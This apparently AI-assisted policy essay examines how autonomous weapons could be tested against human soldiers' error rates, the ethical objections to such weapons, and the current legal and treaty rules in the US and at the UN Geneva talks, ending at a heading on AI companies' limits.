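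The companies also write the crash reports. Jang had a language model read them to decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the written accounts. A unit that describes its own strikes may well play down its part in the same way, even without intending to deceive.

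War lacks most of what made these comparisons possible. American regulators require companies to report crashes, Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, and police forces have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades. A crash is usually obvious, whereas a wrongful attack may look like a successful one until somebody identifies the dead. Waymo also expanded gradually, from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024, on streets where almost nobody was trying to make its cars crash. If an army expanded its trial at that pace, the war might end or the enemy might change tactics before the army had an answer.

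### Harm per strike and total harm

A lower error rate does not guarantee less harm. Robots that halve civilian deaths per strike but make three times as many strikes still raise the total by half:

total harm = number of strikes × harm per strike = 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as much

If robots cause half as much harm per strike as soldiers, total harm stays the same when they make two strikes for every soldier's strike they replace. In general, if they cut harm per strike by a fraction r, total harm rises once they make more than 1/(1 − r) strikes for each one replaced. A robot strike that doesn't replace a soldier's strike adds to total harm, however accurate it is.

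The same arithmetic applies to taxis. At one-fifth of the human crash rate, Waymo's cars cause as many crashes as they prevent when they drive five miles for every human mile they replace. If they replaced no human driving, even a small increase in traffic would add some crashes. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that, because its cars prevent over 80% of the crashes it studies, they would have to increase total traffic by over 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

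Extra strikes might save more civilians than they kill, for example by silencing guns that were shelling a town. To find out, an army would have to estimate what the enemy would otherwise have done, which is far less certain than a count of mistakes. Testers can at least report the expected number of strikes along with the harm per strike, so that nobody presents harm per strike as the total harm.

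Robots may increase the number of strikes by making force easier to use. A government that would not risk a platoon on a raid might send twenty robots, because none of its soldiers would die if they were lost. The comparative standard cannot measure the effect of that choice, because it compares robots with people doing the same task, and without robots the raid would not have happened. Such a raid should instead be compared with no raid. How often governments would make this choice depends on politics and cannot be determined on a test range. Protecting an army's own soldiers is still a real benefit, and some of the raids would be justified.

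### The average day and the worst day

Robots could kill fewer civilians on average than soldiers do and still have a much worse worst day. Soldiers might wrongly kill one civilian every day for 1,000 days, while robots in the same role kill nobody for 999 days and then, after a faulty update, kill 500 civilians in an afternoon. The robots' average would be half the soldiers', but their worst day would be 500 times as bad. If such a day comes at random, on average once in 1,000 days, a 100-day trial has about a 90% chance of missing it. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that frequent with 95% confidence takes 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years.

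People also commit atrocities, such as the My Lai massacre, and an average understates the value of a robot that would refuse to take part in one. Testers therefore need separate limits on the worst case: how many weapons can run one version of the software, how many attacks each can make before a person reviews them, and how quickly someone can stop them all. The army can set and check these limits without needing statistics from past disasters.

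Single crashes have already ended self-driving programmes. Teoh and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. When every car runs the same software, one crash can expose a defect in all of them. It makes sense to stop the fleet until engineers know whether it does, even though one crash is little evidence of a company's crash rate.

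Averages can also hide harm to a particular group. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall but 19% higher for crashes involving cyclists. The cyclist figure rested on three crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's later figures, from a much longer record, show 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists. Military robots might similarly do worse than soldiers around children or people on crutches. If such a group appeared in one engagement in 20, the army would need 940,000 engagements each for robots and soldiers to get 47,000 that involved the group. Staged trials can include these people far more often than they would appear by chance.

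### A test programme for one task

No feasible programme could show that robots behave better than soldiers in war generally. A narrow claim is more realistic. Take a drone that attacks military trucks on rural roads in daylight, and compare it with trained crews who see the same video. An army could proceed in stages, and stop at any of them:

1. **Write down the claim.** Before any trial, the army specifies the roads, weather, software version, human crews and definition of a wrongful attack. It also sets the share of lawful targets the drone must hit, since a drone that never fires would otherwise pass.
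2. **Look for faults in simulation.** Developers run thousands of varied missions and repair what goes wrong. They do not count these results towards the error rate, because they are still changing the product.
3. **Stage trials with real sensors.** An unarmed drone flies over real trucks, civilian vehicles and actors, while a separate team tries to fool it. Crews judge the same scenes. The table of allowed mistakes supplies a pass mark that would stop a very bad drone here, before it has harmed anyone.
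4. **Run the software silently alongside crews in the field.** Outside investigators try to establish who or what each target was.
5. **Use it with a person approving each attack.** The system records its recommendation before the person answers. Otherwise a careful operator's corrections would make the software look better than it is.
6. **Allow limited autonomous use, and renew the permission.** The army caps the number of drones and attacks and investigates every wrongful attack. An update sends the drone back to the third stage, and a new setting requires a new claim.

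The fourth stage needs fewer scenes than it might seem to, because people and software judge the same ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, the army would need about 47,000 scenes in total. If the software made only mistakes that the crews also made, and avoided half of theirs, about 16,000 would be enough. Clustering would raise both figures, so the scenes should come from as many separate missions as possible. Silent running cannot show how an enemy would react to the drone, because the enemy does not yet know what the drone will attack.

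The last stage needs a stopping rule that the army cannot loosen after errors occur. The rule might, for example, withdraw the drone after a fifth wrongful attack within 2,000 engagements. A drone with half the soldiers' error rate would reach that limit in fewer than 1 in 250 such periods, while one with five times their rate would reach it in 97% of them. Because five wrongful attacks is a lot of harm to accept before acting, the army should ground every copy at once if an investigation traces even the first to a software fault.

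Kalra and Paddock proposed a similar approach for cars, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews and rules that change as evidence arrives. If a drone completed all six stages, the evidence would support a claim such as "in daylight, on the roads tested, this version wrongly attacked protected people less often than trained crews using the same video." The evidence would not cover the same roads at night or the village they lead to.

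## Objections that better conduct would not answer

Many critics of autonomous weapons would still oppose the drone on those rural roads even if it completed every stage and wrongly attacked protected people half as often as trained crews. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Christof Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer who had reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, separated the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" He wanted to prohibit full autonomy even if machines would one day clearly surpass people at targeting and save very many lives.

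These objections affect a standard for military robots in different ways. Some rule out any performance test, because no score would answer them. Others allow a test but require a score above the human record. A few leave the required score unchanged and add a condition, such as that a commander must answer for what the weapon does.

### Dignity

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would kill without understanding the value of a human life, because they are not living beings, and would reduce people to data points. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, makes the more legal argument that the rules of distinction and proportionality assume a person judges each use of lethal force. He argues that the authority to kill comes with a duty to make a considered decision, so nobody may hand that authority to an automated process, however accurate.

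These arguments apply to enemy fighters as well as civilians. Heyns accepts that IHL lets an army kill enemy soldiers, but argues that they keep a right to dignity, and that using an algorithm to settle their deaths in advance violates it. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, in which legislators condemn everyone who meets certain criteria before a judge has heard the case. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down. The court relied partly on the passengers' dignity, even though shooting down the plane might save people on the ground.

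Heyns adds that a human attacker may decide that a lawful attack is too awful to carry out. In December 1943, the German pilot Franz Stigler had a damaged Allied bomber at his mercy and escorted it to safety. A robot built to use all the force the law allows would have shot it down.

Trabucco and Heller reply that if machines ever complied with IHL better than soldiers, a ban would mean choosing more deaths over fewer simply because humans were doing the killing. They also say that anyone who makes the ethical argument must assume machines will never reach that point. They are wrong about Heyns, who assumes machines will reach it and accepts that more people would die under a ban. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives.

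The comparison with torture is weak because an interrogator could leave the prisoner alone, whereas the enemy fighter would be attacked either way and only the method changes. The airliner is a closer comparison because the passengers would probably have died anyway, but they were innocent and the fighter is a lawful target. A family living next to the fighter could reasonably ask why the fighter's interest in having a human decide should count for more than their interest in surviving.

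The objection to deciding in advance also applies to many weapons other than robots. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates seldom knows who is there, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know who will step on it. Robert Sparrow makes this comparison in *Robots and Respect*, although he wants a ban. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons. This seems to condemn robots, because nobody decides whether the particular target should live. But Sparrow concedes that a robot may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who launched the robot.

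Sparrow asks whether sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for their humanity. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, but it is a war crime because it shows such contempt. Custom partly decides what counts as mutilation, and Sparrow thinks it also decides whether sending a robot to kill is contemptuous. Most people feel that it is. Trabucco and Heller cite polling in 26 countries that found more than 60% of people opposed autonomous weapons. Sparrow admits that resting the case on convention makes it "much weaker than critics might prefer", but he considers it strong enough to justify a treaty.

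A reply in the same journal, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that there is no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and the weapons armies already accept. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, expect the revulsion to fade as robots become ordinary, as it did with self-checkout machines in supermarkets. Artillery kills indirectly and in large numbers, and few people now call it disrespectful. But familiarity doesn't always remove revulsion, since people still find poison gas abhorrent even though armies used it on a huge scale in the First World War. Nobody knows whether opinion on robots will soften, but if it does, Sparrow's argument will weaken.

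Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, themselves critics of autonomous weapons, acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that opponents who appeal to dignity have had difficulty explaining why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. *Crimes of Dispassion* considers the weapons' users as well as their targets, and argues that systematic killing by machine wears down the users' moral restraint. If so, the damage would appear in the orders they gave later rather than in a robot's error rate. Researchers could look for that effect, but they would have to separate it from the effect of drones and long-range missiles, which also keep the killer at a distance.

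### Nobody fairly to blame

In Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, the problem is a missing culprit. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who could stand trial instead:

- The designers built the system to learn from experience, so they could neither predict nor control what it did.
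- The commanding officer did not order the bombing of surrendering soldiers, and the machine chose its own target.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. If it could suffer, its life would have moral value, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would save nothing.

A court could still convict the officer, but Sparrow says this would make officers "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and concludes that armies may not use such weapons. A low error rate doesn't answer this objection, because even one such bombing in a million flights would leave nobody who could fairly be tried.

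Simpson and Müller reply with Sparrow's own example of the child soldier. A ten-year-old with a rifle may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the commander who armed the child clearly is. Likewise, someone who lets a learner driver take the car out alone is to blame if the learner crashes. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for a robot's actions.

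The child-soldier reply is much stronger for robots that behave badly than for robots that behave well. Arming a child is negligent because the child is likely to kill someone wrongfully. Launching a drone with a better record than trained crews is not negligent, so the officer who launched it can't be blamed for negligence if it then bombs surrendering soldiers. It is therefore hardest to find someone to blame when the robot generally behaves better than soldiers do.

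Simpson and Müller accept a gap of this kind and compare it with the collapse of a bridge. The driver is to blame if he takes a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, and the builder is to blame if he put too much sand in the concrete. But if the builder met a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Such gaps also arise with human soldiers. The inspector general who investigated the Kabul drone strike found no violation of the law of war, although the strike killed ten civilians.

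An army can make someone answerable even when nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that causes hallucinations in a small share of patients. The manufacturer may owe those patients compensation, although it did nothing wrong by selling a useful drug. Similarly, an army could name an officer before each launch who must explain any wrongful attack, arrange compensation and ground the drone if necessary. This would partly satisfy Heyns, who treats accountability as part of the right to life. It would not satisfy Sparrow if he insists on a culprit for every wrongful death, but by that standard many accidental killings by artillery would also be unacceptable.

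### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that using autonomous weapons would be wrong even if the weapons made moral decisions as good as people's, because a machine cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. James Simpson, who summarises their view this way in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), considers the argument unsound.

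When a soldier and a drone both spare a child, the soldier holds fire because the figure ahead is a child, while the drone holds fire because a number has fallen below a threshold. Purves and colleagues liken the machine to a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited sociopaths, even if they all obeyed the laws of war.

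If this is right, the Arkin test measures conduct but not ethics, and the name "ethical governor" overstates what the system does. Sparrow makes a related point in *Robots and Respect*. Rules can separate murder from lawful killing, but he thinks they cannot capture why murder is a great evil, because that depends on a network of moral and emotional responses.

Lucas could accept all this, since he wanted machines that function lawfully and saw no need for ethical ones. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) quotes his view that morality and legality belong to "the system as a whole", which includes the people who design and command it. The post adds that the machines cannot commit war crimes, only malfunction or make mistakes. On this account, the reasons for an attack come from the commander. The commander does supply the general reason,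 such as cutting off the enemy's supplies, but the software classifies a particular truck as carrying ammunition, and the commander may never have considered that truck.

In a more direct reply, *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. A critic who prefers the soldiers purely because of their reasons has to imagine ideal soldiers, which is the mistake Heller identified in other arguments against these weapons.

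Purves and colleagues also argued that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. This argument has less force against software that learns from examples, and if a robot had already outperformed soldiers across a fair range of hard cases, the argument would no longer be a basis for predicting its conduct. The objection about reasons would still stand. A current language model can identify a child and give that as its reason for holding fire, but no test of conduct can prove that it acted for that reason.

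*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both Sparrow's argument about blame and the argument about right reasons. It describes them as arguments for "pro tanto" impermissibility, meaning that they give a genuine reason against the weapons, but one that other reasons may outweigh. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection could be outweighed if robots prove significantly better than soldiers, for instance because they make fewer mistakes. A robot that only matched soldiers would therefore not be good enough to outweigh it. It is unclear how much better a robot would have to be, because nobody has said how many lives would outweigh the importance of acting for the right reasons.

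### Killing that a better robot could avoid

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood accepts everything Arkin hoped robots could do and uses it to argue against lethal robots. If a robot aimed better than any sniper, thought faster than any soldier and could walk up to an armed man because nobody minded losing it, it would seldom need to kill. International law forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, so Wood concludes that armies should build robots that stop fighters without killing them. He considers a lethal robot illegal until a state has tested it and shown that it meets this rule.

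Wood's argument depends on what the robot can do. A drone armed with a missile can't disable a truck crew without killing them, and no aircraft can take a prisoner. A fighter with a wounded leg may still be able to shoot. IHL also generally lets soldiers kill an enemy fighter who has neither surrendered nor been put out of action, so Wood is asking more of robots than armies usually ask of people. But if a manufacturer advertises that its ground robot can safely approach and inspect a rifleman, it is fair to ask why the robot has to kill him. A test based on Wood's argument would count the fighters a robot killed when it could have disabled them, which the Arkin test does not do.

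### How much malfunction would be fair

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow suggests that perfection may be the right standard for protecting non-combatants from deliberate or negligent attack. An officer cannot excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that other officers kill three. Soldiers can obey the law, so we may expect them to, even if they seldom do so perfectly. Heyns, a critic of these weapons, thinks 100% compliance is too much to ask of a machine because people do not achieve it either.

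In defending robots, Simpson and Müller also reject perfection as the standard, but they agree with Sparrow that an army may not endanger some people merely to lower the total number of deaths. To show why, they extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In their version, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, and a government can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
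|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more people than E, but it benefits the rest by making a million people five times as likely to die. Those million could reasonably refuse it. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer than before. H would be fairer than G where it was available.

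Simpson and Müller argue that good military robots resemble G. The army's own soldiers leave the battlefield and face no risk, while civilians on the other side face less risk than they did from human troops. Nothing like H is available, because the civilians cannot leave the battlefield as the soldiers can. They also describe villagers in a valley that floods. A new dam creates a new danger, because it might burst, but the villagers benefit if they are less likely to drown than before.

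An army may therefore use robots that sometimes kill civilians by mistake, on two conditions. The civilians' risk of unjust death must be lower than an all-human force would impose, and it must be as low as is technically feasible. Suppose soldiers wrongly attack 10 people in every 1,000 engagements, and engineers could build a robot that wrongly attacks 4. If the number of engagements stayed the same, a robot that wrongly attacked 6 would meet the first condition but not the second. If a human veto brought the 4 down to 1, the second condition would seem to require the veto.

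The first condition is also harder to meet than the Arkin test, because it concerns the risk people actually face. A robot with a lower error rate than soldiers can still add to that risk by fighting more often, so it could pass the Arkin test and fail this condition. The average can also hide a failure, as it does under policy F. Imagine a town of 10,000 people in which soldiers would wrongly kill 1 person in 1,000, for a total of 10. Robots would wrongly kill 1 in 5,000 of most residents but 1 in 100 of the 200 who use crutches, because the software mistakes crutches for rifles. About 4 people would die instead of 10, but the 200 who use crutches would be in ten times as much danger as before.

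Some advocates of drones report that villagers in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone attacks to operations by the Pakistani army. Sparrow answers the argument from benefit by calling such consent coerced, because the army in effect offers to risk people's lives with robots and threatens to send soldiers otherwise. The dam example hides this problem, because nature causes the flood, whereas in war the same government may be responsible for both the danger and the means of reducing it. If the government is entitled to fight, and would do so even without robots, the reduced risk still benefits the villagers. Simpson and Müller leave open whether it would, acknowledging that robots may make leaders too ready to go to war.

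### What each objection would require

The objections lead to different conclusions about Robot A from the checkpoint example, which wrongly kills 1 person per 1,000 engagements, while careful soldiers wrongly kill 2.

| Objection | Effect on the standard | What Robot A would need |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch and Asaro on dignity | Rules out any performance test | No score would do; a person must decide on each killing |
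| Sparrow on respect | Rules out any performance test while attitudes last | A change in what people consider disrespectful |
| Sparrow on perfection | Raises the pass mark | No unlawful attacks on civilians |
| Purves and colleagues on reasons | Raises the pass mark | A lead large enough to outweigh the missing reasons |
| Wood on necessity | Raises the pass mark | Evidence that it doesn't kill fighters it could disable |
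| Simpson and Müller on risk | Raises the pass mark | Less total risk to civilians, and no safer design available |
| Sparrow on blame | Adds a condition | Someone who can fairly take the blame |
| Heyns on dignity and accountability | Adds a condition | Meaningful human control |

Heyns belongs in the last row because he objects only to weapons that people do not meaningfully control. He imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians. An army might lawfully bomb the building, but a small autonomous weapon could enter and kill only the commander. He thinks people could keep meaningful control of this weapon because a person has picked the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch. He suggests that armies may be obliged to use controlled weapons that target properly, though he would give them up if the danger of misuse elsewhere were too great.

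This sort of control does not require a person to approve every shot. Heyns can imagine that it would be enough to program the machine and keep a real chance to override it, provided that events do not move too fast for anyone to intervene. The drone on the rural roads could probably meet his condition if it flew for an hour over one stretch of road while a named officer watched and could call it back. A swarm that hunted across a whole province for a week, out of radio contact, could not meet it, however few mistakes it made.

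## What laws, treaties and military tests now require

An officer who wanted to send that drone over the rural roads would first have to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which sets no permitted error rate. Distinction is a fixed prohibition, proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected, and the rule on precautions requires the officer to compare the available means of attack.

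### How careful an attacker has to be

The rule of distinction forbids armies to aim at civilians or to use a weapon that nobody can direct at a particular military target. The treaties give no figure for how often a weapon may miss. Judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried to set a numerical standard in 2011, when they convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. They treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target in the town of Knin as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not explained its basis, and a majority then overturned the convictions. To set a permitted error rate for robots, a court would need evidence of the error rates that careful armies achieve, which nobody has collected.

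A soldier who kills a farmer after reasonably mistaking his sickle for a rifle has not chosen to attack a civilian, so the killing alone does not prove a breach of the law. Testing makes this defence harder to use. If an army has found that its drone makes the same mistake in 6 of every 1,000 engagements, the officer who launches it knows that some farmers will probably die. A lawyer might count those deaths as expected harm under the proportionality rule, or argue that the officer took too few precautions. An army that never measures its drone's mistakes avoids this difficulty, which is a good reason to make testing compulsory.

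The same tribunal set out the usual test for proportionality in 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. With an autonomous weapon, that person is the officer who activates it, perhaps hours before it strikes. The court would judge what the officer knew about the weapon and the area. Even if the robot usually chose as well as a reasonable commander, that would not excuse an officer who had no grounds for expecting it to.

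The duty to take precautions is the legal rule closest to the comparative standard. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Lucas, along with Trabucco and Heller, concluded that an army must therefore use whichever of its soldiers or machines is likely to comply best. The duty is weaker than that because of the word "feasible", which Britain and several other states take to mean practically possible in all the circumstances, including military ones. A commander may save a scarce guided missile for a harder target, and need not wait for a better-trained crew if an enemy truck will be gone in five minutes.

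Suppose a commander could attack an ammunition truck with either a piloted drone or an autonomous one, both ready and equally likely to destroy it. If she knows that the piloted drone wrongly hits civilians half as often, she has to use it. If nobody has measured the autonomous drone's error rate, she cannot make the comparison, and Article 57 has no rule for choosing between the drones. Her separate duty to do everything feasible to verify the target favours the drone whose mistakes she understands. In both cases she compares the weapons available for that attack, and the average soldier's record over a whole war matters only if it helps her predict how those weapons will perform.

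### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of the same treaty obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers usually base this review on the weapon's design, intended use and test results. They check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can aim it and limit its effects. They can also attach conditions, for example by approving a missile for use at sea but not near a port.

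Legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies the rule-following standard, so a weapon can pass without being compared with soldiers. Lawyers reviewing a rifle can leave most questions about targets to the soldier who will carry it. An autonomous weapon makes part of those decisions itself, so they need to know how often it selects the wrong object, in what weather and among what kinds of people. Article 36 sets no minimum number of trials, and each state judges its own weapons without having to publish the result. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

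Software updates raise the question of when to repeat a review. The GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group on these weapons, proposed in its December 2025 draft that states review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted the group to delete "significant" because the word could make the rule too permissive. The objection is reasonable, since a developer may not know that a change is significant until someone has tested it. But fully reviewing every small correction would delay fixes for known faults. Running a short set of standard tests after every update, with a full review if the results change, would address most of both problems.

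The group's definition of an autonomous weapon could extend reviews to equipment that is not itself a weapon. It covers weapons and components "operating together" that are "capable of" finding and attacking a target. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, a different sensor may supply the target each time, so it may be impossible to say in advance which pieces make up the weapon. States might then have to review a sensor or a data-processing program merely because it could supply data to an autonomous weapon. These extra reviews would take a lot of work, but the errors in Kabul and Minab began with the information people had about the target, which a review of the missile alone would have missed.

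### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026) still treated that version as current. The same month, Tan argued that the Pentagon's definitions needed an update but not an overhaul.

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can do this by deciding where to send a weapon, what it may attack and for how long, so a person does not have to approve each attack. As the Arms Control Association notes, the phrase has lacked a clear definition, so two officers could reasonably disagree about whether a given drone complies.

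Developers must show through testing that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must keep to the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask for instructions. If its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this when the military need is urgent. Some defensive systems that people supervise, such as guns that protect a ship against incoming missiles, do not need this approval.

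These tests are demanding, but "as anticipated" means as the designers and users expect. If the makers of Robot B in the checkpoint example had predicted its six wrongful killings per 1,000 engagements, it would have worked as anticipated. Officials could still reject Robot B because the directive also requires compliance with the laws of war, but they would have to decide for themselves that six was too many. The directive does not require them to find out how many mistakes soldiers make.

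### The Senate's draft and the final defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would write much of this into law. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also spelled out what human judgement involves. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control if something failed, and record how they selected targets.

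The draft required testing in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, in almost the same words as the directive. It added that weapons must be robust enough to "minimize failures", again without giving a number. A repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The weapon's records of target selection could help turn this list into an error rate if they covered every engagement, including those in which the weapon held fire.

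The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic trials for the Pentagon and reports to Congress, would check the weapons. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had already roughly halved its staff in May 2025. The army, navy and air force run most of the trials themselves, so the cut would mainly leave fewer independent people to check their plans and results.

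If the number of trials also fell by two-thirds, from 3,000 to 1,000, a test without errors would be much weaker evidence. Testers could say with the same confidence only that the weapon errs less than 3 times in 1,000 engagements, rather than less than once.

On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released text of the negotiated defence bill. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), the House and Senate released separate versions that day and still had differences to settle. The research and testing part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on the test office's deputy directors, a repository for tests and evaluations, and an alternative route through testing for some programmes. None of the headings in that part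 mentions human judgement or a repository for incidents with autonomous weapons. Congress may have moved the Senate's rules on those subjects to a later part of the bill rather than dropped them, but they were not yet law on 8 December.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and other unmanned systems should reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". A larger fleet could supply far more test data, but it would also give a software fault many more chances to do harm before testers found it.

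### What the Geneva text contains

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The expert group spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a list of "elements" for a possible new instrument. It adopted the list by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The ICRC commented on the July draft, in which states were to do the following:

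- refrain from using an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires;
- make sure that it identifies, selects and engages targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, and that people can trace and explain how it works;
- test it in realistic and variable operational environments;
- keep human judgement and control over it.

The group's December 2025 draft gives the fullest account of what that control might mean in practice. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission, for example through real-time learning, without a person's involvement. People would have to be able to switch it off in time or rely on it to deactivate or destroy itself. The draft does not require a person to confirm each target.

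The December draft does not compare weapons with soldiers or set a permitted number of mistakes. "Adequately" reliable means reliable enough for people to use the weapon lawfully, which is the rule-following standard. The omissions may be partly due to missing data, since diplomats could hardly agree on a human baseline that no army has measured. But they might have avoided a number even with perfect data, because several governments did not want any new obligations.

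The text changed before its adoption. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the group finished. At a UN meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The chair told the same meeting that the final version still required human judgement and control, and measures to ensure people could understand a weapon's likely effects. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

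Governments interpret even the agreed words differently. On 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record in a United Nations session that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant human control. It added that "must" in the text binds each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. If other governments read the text this way, it will change very little for them.

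### Two more years of drafting

Governments then had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol in 25 days of meetings in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the CCW committee, proposed a slower plan, with 15 days of meetings in each of 2027 and 2028 and a "draft protocol" at the end. 163 countries voted for a resolution on 29 October, which Løvold (2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*) took as evidence of broad political support for international controls.

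But the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so wide support is not enough. Their conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to the legal news service Jurist, the states told the expert group to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty.

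The United States preferred voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions. Reuters reported in March, in an article carried by ThePrint, that the United States and Russia both considered existing law sufficient. Russia went further at the United Nations meeting in September, where its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional limits and said each state should choose its own methods of human control. The delegate also argued, without offering measurements, that the weapons have large advantages that can reduce harm. This is close to Arkin's prediction, but Russia used it to oppose new restrictions, while Arkin supported a moratorium until the robots were proven.

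The seven states that proposed a protocol, and many others, argue that the laws of war were written without automated targeting in mind. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour midway through the conference, though Jurist says the total includes states that were only open to negotiating one.

The ICRC wants two rules that go beyond the agreed elements. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. This wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces, criminals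 and terrorists would obtain them.

The other rule would allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained a similar restriction, but the July version left it out. Unlike a bus that an army has borrowed, a tank is very unlikely to become a civilian object between the weapon's launch and its strike. The weapon also wouldn't have to distinguish fighters from civilians, which is much harder than identifying a tank. The rule would not protect the tank's crew, since IHL allows an army to attack them.

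### Limits set by AI companies

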